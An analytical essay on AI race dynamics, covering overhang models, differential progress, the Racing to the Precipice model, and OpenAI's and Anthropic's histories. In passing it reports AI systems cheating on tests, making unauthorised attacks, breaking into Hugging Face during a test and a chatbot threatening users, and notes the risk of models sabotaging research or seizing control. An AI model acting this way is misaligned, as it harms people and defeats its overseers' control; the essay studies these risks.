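Suppose the world's AI hardware starts at 1 and triples every year, and capability equals hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the best known method, which also starts at 1. When capability is between 100 and 1,000, AI is dangerous enough for researchers to learn what they need to know from it but still weak enough to control. Above 1,000, a mistake may be permanent. Researchers therefore want capability to take as long as possible to rise from 100 to 1,000.

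Suppose someone discovers a method at the start that is ten times as efficient. Capability after t years is then 10 × 3^t. It reaches 100 when 3^t = 10, after ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years, and 1,000 after 4.2 years, so researchers get 2.1 years in the danger zone.

If the discovery comes after 4.5 years, hardware alone will already have raised capability to 100 at 4.2 years and 140 at 4.5 years. The new method then raises it to 1,400 at once. Researchers get only the 0.3 years between capability reaching 100 and that jump.

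| Method found | Yearly hardware growth | Enters danger zone | Leaves it | Years inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 |
| After 4.5 years | 3 times | 4.2 years | 4.5 years | 0.3 |
| After 6.3 years or never | 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 |
| At the start | 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 |
| At the start | 10 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 |

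With hardware tripling, researchers get 1.8 more years in the danger zone from the early discovery than from the one at 4.5 years, and AI leaves the zone only about four months sooner. That is a net benefit if work on nearly dangerous models is much more useful than work done beforehand.

But the example doesn't support making every discovery as soon as possible. A method found in the first 2.1 years has the same effect as one found on the first day, because the hardware is still too weak for it to matter. A method found after 6.3 years also leaves researchers the full 2.1 years, and they enter the zone later. The bad time to find it is in between. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a discovery doesn't know where it is on this timeline.

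The larger weakness is that early success can attract money for more hardware. If hardware then grows fivefold each year, the early discovery gives only 1.1 more years in the danger zone than the late one, and AI leaves the zone 1.6 years sooner. With tenfold growth, the early discovery gives 0.7 more years there, and AI leaves 2.5 years sooner. The late discovery would attract investment too, but in this example AI has already passed 1,000 by then.

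Ngo and his critics argued in 2026 about how well this reasoning fits the world. Ngo cited figures showing that AI investment made up 39 per cent of inflation-adjusted US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies were spending more on capital projects than the whole world was investing in oil and gas. He also thought many AI safety people had undermined the argument by taking seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that capability leaps ahead without new chips. If they are right, he wrote, work meant to reduce the hardware overhang has been bringing that leap closer.

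One critic replied that even a software-only singularity would go more slowly on fewer chips. It would start sooner, which is a drawback, but the dangerous part would last longer. The critic conceded that impressive products could undermine the argument by attracting investment in hardware. Another commenter said that chip factories were already at capacity, so more money would not produce many more chips soon. A third thought that companies would have rushed to buy hardware whenever the race began, and that a later race would have moved faster.

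Others were less persuaded that the earlier acceleration had worked out. One thought AI would probably start to improve itself before anyone had used up the overhang, and while hardware spending was growing fastest, which would make the timing of the acceleration about as bad as it could be. A reader who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing said that recent events counted against it, and doubted that a four-year delay would have made later progress much faster.

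The critics are right that the argument is coherent, and Ngo's comment about compounding progress doesn't refute it. But it holds only if hardware grows at roughly the same rate whether or not AI succeeds early, and the boom after ChatGPT makes that assumption hard to defend.

### Measuring differential progress

Differential progress is supposed to justify safety work that also makes AI more capable. Suppose dangerous AI is 100 steps of capability research away, and each year the world takes ten of those steps and one step of safety research. Dangerous AI arrives after ten years, with ten safety steps done. A new team that adds one step of each kind a year shortens the time to 9.1 years but raises the number of safety steps done by then to 18.

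This matches a commenter's argument on Ngo's essay that producing equal amounts of safety and capability research would improve on the status quo. In general, extra work helps if its ratio of safety to capability is higher than the world's, which here is one to ten. But if the team's success leads investors to pay for nine more capability steps a year, dangerous AI arrives after five years with ten safety steps done. The world then has half the time it would have had without the team and is no better prepared.

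Another commenter objected that nobody knows what counts as a unit of either kind of research, and that people tend to overvalue the safety side of their own work. Richard Ren and his colleagues attempted a measurement in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it.

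About half the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability, as one of the researchers explained in the comments under *What just happened?*. The correlated benchmarks included tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which RLHF trains it to do. A laboratory can report progress in safety on such a test just by building a more capable model. Ren and his colleagues recommended that researchers report the correlation with capability instead of arguing in words that their work is about safety.

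The result supports Ngo's complaint that the line between the two kinds of research had blurred, but it is about tests, and a useful method can be evaluated with a poor test. A high correlation with capability doesn't make a property unimportant. People want truthful models even if truthfulness improves with scale, though they may not need safety researchers to provide it. And a test unrelated to capability may still measure nothing of value.

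A reader asked for the same figures for models from 2025 and 2026, but nobody in the discussion supplied them. The tests of GPT-6 Astra show why they would be useful. Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated less than Sol in OpenAI's own test but made more unauthorised attacks in the British government's test, a difference that a single correlation would hide.

How much a researcher adds by solving a safety problem also depends on the solution's commercial value. One commenter argued that companies will eventually fix obvious faults in their products, so helping them do it early mostly speeds up the next model. The commenter concluded that researchers should prefer problems that companies can't yet see or don't care about. Another replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not alarming enough for the world to wait for a solution, in which case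 early work still helps. RLHF fits the first commenter's argument fairly well, because companies badly wanted models that followed instructions. Readable reasoning fits it less well, since a company may gain by giving it up.

### Ngo's thesis and the replies

Ngo's general thesis is that researchers who defend a project by its expected effect on the whole future can nearly always find a favourable story, because they have so many possible effects to choose from. He thinks the community made this worse by assuming good faith and avoiding public criticism of powerful people.

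He outlines how the meaning of "alignment research" broadened. Christiano first worked on theories of how to align AI, then developed RLHF to make such methods practical. Amodei scaled up language models partly to make work like Christiano's possible. Each project was further from the original problem than the one before, yet people came to treat them all as central examples of alignment research.

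Ngo uses "pessimization" for the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that ordinary causes explain most such cases among activists, and that it is better to study those causes directly. Ngo hopes to describe the mechanism more precisely, and has said that failing to do so should count against the concept. For now, the objection is strong, because cases such as Christiano's mistaken forecast about debate can be explained without a special theory.

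Another commenter thought that honest disagreement explained more than self-deception did. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making them more capable. So will someone who cares more about how good the future is than about raising the chance of surviving to see it. Ngo could reply that such beliefs are convenient for people whose employers build AI, but that doesn't make them insincere or false.

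When critics asked him to weigh the benefits against the harm, Ngo answered that such defences rely on counterfactuals nobody can check. He would like the community to treat them as rationalisation by default, unless the person has shown they are willing to criticise an employer. One critic replied that there was no good alternative to reasoning about counterfactuals, and that such a strict norm would rule out many good plans.

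Part of the dispute was about which baseline to use. One commenter argued that alignment would be further ahead, at today's level of capability, if everyone worried about safety had refused to work on capabilities. Another replied that the proper comparison was with a world in which the community had never existed, and that alignment was further ahead than it would have been in that world. The first commenter largely agreed. Both comparisons are legitimate. The community could have left the world better prepared than it would have been without it and still have done much less good than it could have.

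*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* considers whether a different strategy would have worked better, and says that winning more fights inside the companies would probably have required outside pressure, which was scarce.

Marks's reply, that models as capable as today's could behave far worse than they do, remains the strongest because it is about results. One commenter disputed the comparison, arguing that a company that can't make its models behave can't sell them, and so can't pay for the next ones. On this view, without alignment research the world might have had weaker models, rather than equally capable and much more dangerous ones.

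Commercial pressure on its own would probably have removed the faults that customers notice and left many of the others. Companies don't need their models to behave perfectly. Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot on the market after it had threatened users. Laboratories can also use a model internally before it is fit to sell, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

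Marks also defends small improvements because he hopes that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. For this to work, every generation must fail to seize control, not sabotage the research, and be good enough at it to help. On this plan, making the next model slightly more honest could matter a great deal. Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a model is to being able to take over, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed.

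## Whether safety-motivated founders raise or lower overall risk

Marks's plan, in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, depends on someone careful building the strongest models. Altman, Musk and Amodei all gave some version of this as a reason for founding a laboratory. Other people with the same fears think founding one was among the worst things the three men could have done.

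### The case for founding and the case against

If the technology will be built anyway, whoever builds it first chooses the precautions. A careful laboratory can test for longer, withhold a dangerous model and write safety rules that others copy. Governments may also take its warnings more seriously, because a company that calls its product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interests.

But people can earn that credibility without founding anything. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in 2024, risking shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In the comments under *What just happened?*, Kulveit points out that people listen to Kokotajlo because he joined OpenAI and then left. If he had been more far-sighted and refused to join, he would have had trouble getting noticed.

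The main argument against founding another lab is that one more competitor leaves everyone less time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers the reply that one more racer adds little danger if the others are racing already. It answers that no one is certain to race, and that entering gives rivals a reason to speed up, so a lab that enters because it fears a race can help cause one. A rumour that Anthropic was building a chatbot may have hastened ChatGPT's release, which would be a small example of this effect. Someone who stays out also has more ways to persuade others to stop.

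Founders also need money. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an autumn 2024 article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that a laboratory can raise about $100 billion only if it looks normal to investors or belongs to a company that is already rich. It questions whether researchers should keep leaving to start new laboratories, because each one takes longer to catch up. It argues that making ChatGPT or Gemini somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe system that nobody uses, so worried researchers might do best to join Google. The article also predicted that Anthropic would struggle to thrive on its own, which now looks wrong.

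### A break-even point

Suppose the existing laboratories have a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever of them first builds very powerful AI. A new, more careful laboratory would have only a 5 per cent chance, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it gets there first. If its arrival changes nothing else, the overall risk becomes:

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 12%

But the newcomer makes every laboratory hurry. If haste raises every laboratory's risk by the same proportion, founding the new one lowers overall risk only if that increase is less than 25% (15/12 = 1.25).

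| Existing laboratories' risk | Newcomer's risk | Chance newcomer is first | Average before haste | Haste can raise risk by up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| 15% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 15% | 10% | 30% | 13.5% | 11% |
| 15% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 8% | 5% | 30% | 7.1% | 13% |

A new laboratory reduces risk less by beating a competitor that is already fairly careful. This weakens the case for founding OpenAI, because its founders most wanted to beat DeepMind, where Legg shared their fears. The case for Anthropic is stronger on this point, since its founding may also have slowed OpenAI.

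Influencing rivals can matter as much as winning. If the newcomer has no chance of being first but its example cuts the others' risk from 15 to 13 per cent, founding it still helps as long as haste raises risk by less than 15 per cent. If it also keeps its 30 per cent chance of winning, that limit rises to 42 per cent.

Comparing these margins with the estimates of how far people worried about AI safety sped up AI development requires an assumption about how much each lost month of preparation raises risk. If losing a month raises everyone's risk by 2 per cent, the newcomer in the first row can bring powerful AI forward by about 11 months before it does more harm than good. If losing a month raises risk by only half a per cent, the limit is almost four years. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the launch of ChatGPT is well within both limits. An acceleration of three years from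 founding OpenAI would be within only the longer one.

Founders also have to estimate how careful they are, and they are poor judges of this. Suppose three laboratories each carry a 10 per cent risk, but each founder believes that their own laboratory carries 5 per cent and the others carry 15. Each will conclude that the world is better off with their laboratory in it. But replacing one laboratory with another would not change the risk, and the haste caused by competition only does harm. Founders can make this mistake without being dishonest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

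### The race to the precipice

The break-even calculation treats each laboratory's carefulness as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much care developers would choose to take if they were competing. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two years before OpenAI was founded.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

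A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the teams' enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. In equilibrium they all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Neither more nor less safety pays when the gain equals the cost:

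s = μ / (e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams give these results when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
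|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely throughout the table. Knowing more about their own and their rivals' capabilities does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead.

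Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when capability matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The teams would all do better if every team took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and calculates a team's average payoff, which at full enmity is the chance of winning multiplied by the average safety level. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, both numbers are 0.2, so the payoff is 0.04. If all five took full precautions, each would average 0.2, five times as much. But a team that took full precautions alone would probably lose the race.

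### What the model says about founders

In this model, a new founder adds another team to the race. Suppose capability and skimping on safety count equally towards winning (μ = 1), each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding a third team then raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. The founder's fear of AI makes no difference in the model, because every team already dislikes disaster to the same degree and still cuts its precautions.

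In this model, a founder can best reduce risk by lowering the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. OpenAI's charter makes a similar commitment to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. But some of OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis would become a dictator if DeepMind won. That fear was one of their reasons for founding OpenAI, and in the model it amounts to enmity close to 1, which is a reason to expect a dangerous race.

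Armstrong and colleagues' findings on how knowledge affects risk have become more relevant since 2013. They thought AI researchers were then close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Scaling laws later let a laboratory estimate how good its next model would be, and public tests show roughly where its rivals stand.

Still, the model omits most of what a founder might hope to change. It assumes that all the teams have the same values and that only the winner's AI is dangerous. Teams choose their precautions once, so nobody can learn from an accident, and no government can step in. Most importantly, the model leaves out when AI arrives, so a newcomer can make rivals less careful but can't make AI arrive earlier. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be changed to vary the enmity between teams or let the race unfold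 over time.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI development over time. In the model, each of three laboratories decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain, but each considers only its own share of that loss when setting its pace. The laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

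Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the comparisons between policies are more useful. Adding laboratories gives each of them more reason to race and raises the total risk in the cases Gan calculated. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule for all laboratories would.

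Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately, because nobody could get ahead. This is compatible with Bostrom's worry that openness keeps rivals dangerously close, since Bostrom was thinking of rivals who could still win by a month, and in Gan's ideal case nobody can. Real laboratories keep some of their research private and publish the rest late, so they are nearer to Bostrom's case.

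*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the gap between what a company has built and what it has released. It assumes that a new capability earns profits and creates danger only after a deployment delay. This is usually true of profits, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that a capability may create danger before it is deployed.

### OpenAI under pressure, 2023–2025

By 2023 OpenAI was a fair test of whether a company would keep to its founding purpose once it had succeeded. Its nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Sutskever was one of the four directors who made the decision.

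Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. The board also approached Anthropic about a merger, which Amodei declined.

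The crisis was about more than safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate blamed Altman's firing on a breakdown in trust and found that worries about product safety had not caused it. Toner, who lost her board seat, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. The two explanations are compatible, because a board can't supervise safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it. The directors' legal power gave them little control once the staff and the main investor opposed them.

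In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI closed the team. Interconnects argues that OpenAI could have kept such a promise for most of its history, but not once it needed so much capital and had so many competitors.

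Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left that October, and his team closed. Ngo, who was on the team, says this was his main reason for leaving. He could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research. He also thinks most of OpenAI's alignment researchers got worse at dealing with dishonesty and pressure while they were there.

These departures are good evidence that some people were still motivated by safety, because those who left gave up money and influence. The departures are less encouraging about the company, which lost many of the people most likely to object to later decisions.

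In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It needed the money, and a funding round led by SoftBank would have shrunk by billions of dollars if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. After protests and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. When it finished restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and about 26 per cent of the shares, and OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits. The directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety. The investors got most of what they wanted, but outside pressure led OpenAI to keep more of the original arrangement than its leaders had first planned.

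### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic's early supporters often understood that it would not push the frontier of AI, but its public commitments were more limited. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, said that the company generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The company also promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities, but it did not promise to stay behind the frontier.

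The next month, the press reported on an investor presentation in which Anthropic described plans for a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, at a cost of about $1 billion over 18 months. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. That autumn, Interconnects noted that Anthropic had repeatedly said it did not want to contribute to a race, but now had what many considered the best model on the market.

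Ngo says that if Amodei had publicly stated an intention not to advance capabilities, outsiders and Anthropic's own staff could have responded when he changed course. No employee had publicly resigned over the change when Ngo wrote, and he suspects this is because it came in small steps. The complaint is fair, though Anthropic's defenders can say that the company never broke a written promise on this point. By contrast, the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped was in writing.

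Competitive pressure also affects the safety teams. Marks says he publishes less of his research than he used to. Some of it is too routine to publish, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes models more valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who want to win commercially or fear helping competitors. A laboratory that cared only about making every company's AI safe would have little reason to withhold such work.

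Marks thinks that speeding up one's preferred developer is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and his case doesn't depend on Anthropic winning. He instead recommends organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and the government institutes. He finds Anthropic's leaders reasonable in how they respond to requests from safety staff, but adds that if they have fooled him, they would probably fool his readers too.

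### Calling for a slowdown while racing

In July 2026 a letter from employees called for AI development to slow down. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a similar call. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination of the industry's pace and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the general aim nine days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, as Reuters reported.

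Founders who worry about AI but keep developing it are not necessarily hypocritical. Amodei's reason for not simply stopping is that a company that slows its research alone may lose its lead to a rival, and in Gan's model stopping alone also achieves fairly little. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks a pause would do much more good later, when AI is more dangerous, and that a voluntary one now could use up people's willingness to pause when it matters. Ngo is sceptical of this kind of reasoning, and an obvious weakness is that a company could use it to postpone a pause every year.

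Someone who races only because others do should support rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's record on such rules is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and no limits on how fast companies may develop AI, so each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

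### Why people who feared AI kept building it

Ngo attributes this to self-deception. He borrows a distinction between saints, schemers and sycophants, and thinks many people in the laboratories were closest to sycophants, who avoid criticising powerful people or even thinking badly of them. Kulveit adds that people's beliefs drift until the well-paid choice seems harmless or even helpful, that few tell themselves they will endanger everyone for money, and that clever people just find better justifications. Ngo compares a safety researcher who hopes to speed up AI at just the right moment to an investor who knows a market is a bubble but expects to sell before it bursts.

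If Ngo is right, people's reasons should keep changing while their conclusion stays the same. Altman argued that quick progress would use up spare chips, then made plans for new chip factories, which fits this pattern well. Ngo proposes that people say in advance what would change their minds, then admit it when events prove them wrong.

Ngo's critics see honest disagreement about facts. Marks compares some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that they also help their army fight. Someone who thinks war is inevitable can sincerely choose that work. Ngo accepts the comparison but thinks it shows how a movement drifts from its original goal. In his view, if enough people who set out to prevent a war end up improving weapons, outsiders can no longer tell the sincere ones from those who are rationalising or lying.

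If the disagreement is honest, people should make sacrifices that follow from their beliefs, and several have. Christiano opposed scaling up GPT-2, by Ngo's account, and later left OpenAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped publishing its research by default because it feared helping others build dangerous AI. But few laboratory leaders have said what evidence would make them stop development.

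Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google forced out in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres blame ideology for the push to build superhuman AI. In their 2024 paper, summarised by Silva (2026) in *Whose Safety?*, they group together seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace them partly to eugenics. In their account, these movements promise a paradise created by superhuman AI and threaten an apocalypse if it goes wrong. The threat doesn't deter believers but, in Silva's words, "animates their quest to develop it first".

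The ideological explanation predicts that believers will start laboratories before there is money in it, as the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI did, and that they will neglect people whom AI is already harming. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. But Silva's definitions put research on discrimination under ethics and research on misaligned or misused AI under safety, which accounts for at least part of the difference. Ideology can't explain why Zuckerberg, who called such fears hysterical, joined the race, or why people with much the same beliefs as the founders campaign to stop it.

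The last, structural explanation is that chips cost so much, and being first is worth so much, that any founder would end up acting in roughly the same way. Felstead notes that competition can push laboratories into a race to the bottom whether or not anyone intends it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simulated race cut corners because of the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove them to do it. An experiment with simplified choices can't show how a company's board would act, but it suggests that picking cautious people is not enough.

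| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | Reasons change, but the work continues | Altman's chip plans | Costly resignations |
| Honest disagreement | People act on their beliefs at a cost | Christiano's choices | Few leaders say what would make them stop |
| Ideology | Believers build before it pays | DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 | Meta's race; believers who oppose building |
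| Structure | Laboratories grow alike as costs rise | OpenAI's lost profit cap, Anthropic's lost pause promise | Anthropic's delay with Claude; its better terms for METR |

The structural explanation best fits the years after ChatGPT's release, when very different founders loosened their commitments in similar ways. It explains little about 2010 or 2015, when there was hardly any market to compete for and fear of AI was one of the main reasons to enter. Founders' beliefs therefore seem to matter most when they decide whether to start a laboratory, and after that mainly where someone has built those beliefs into arrangements that are hard to undo. For example, the attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because its founders had made it a charity ten years earlier.
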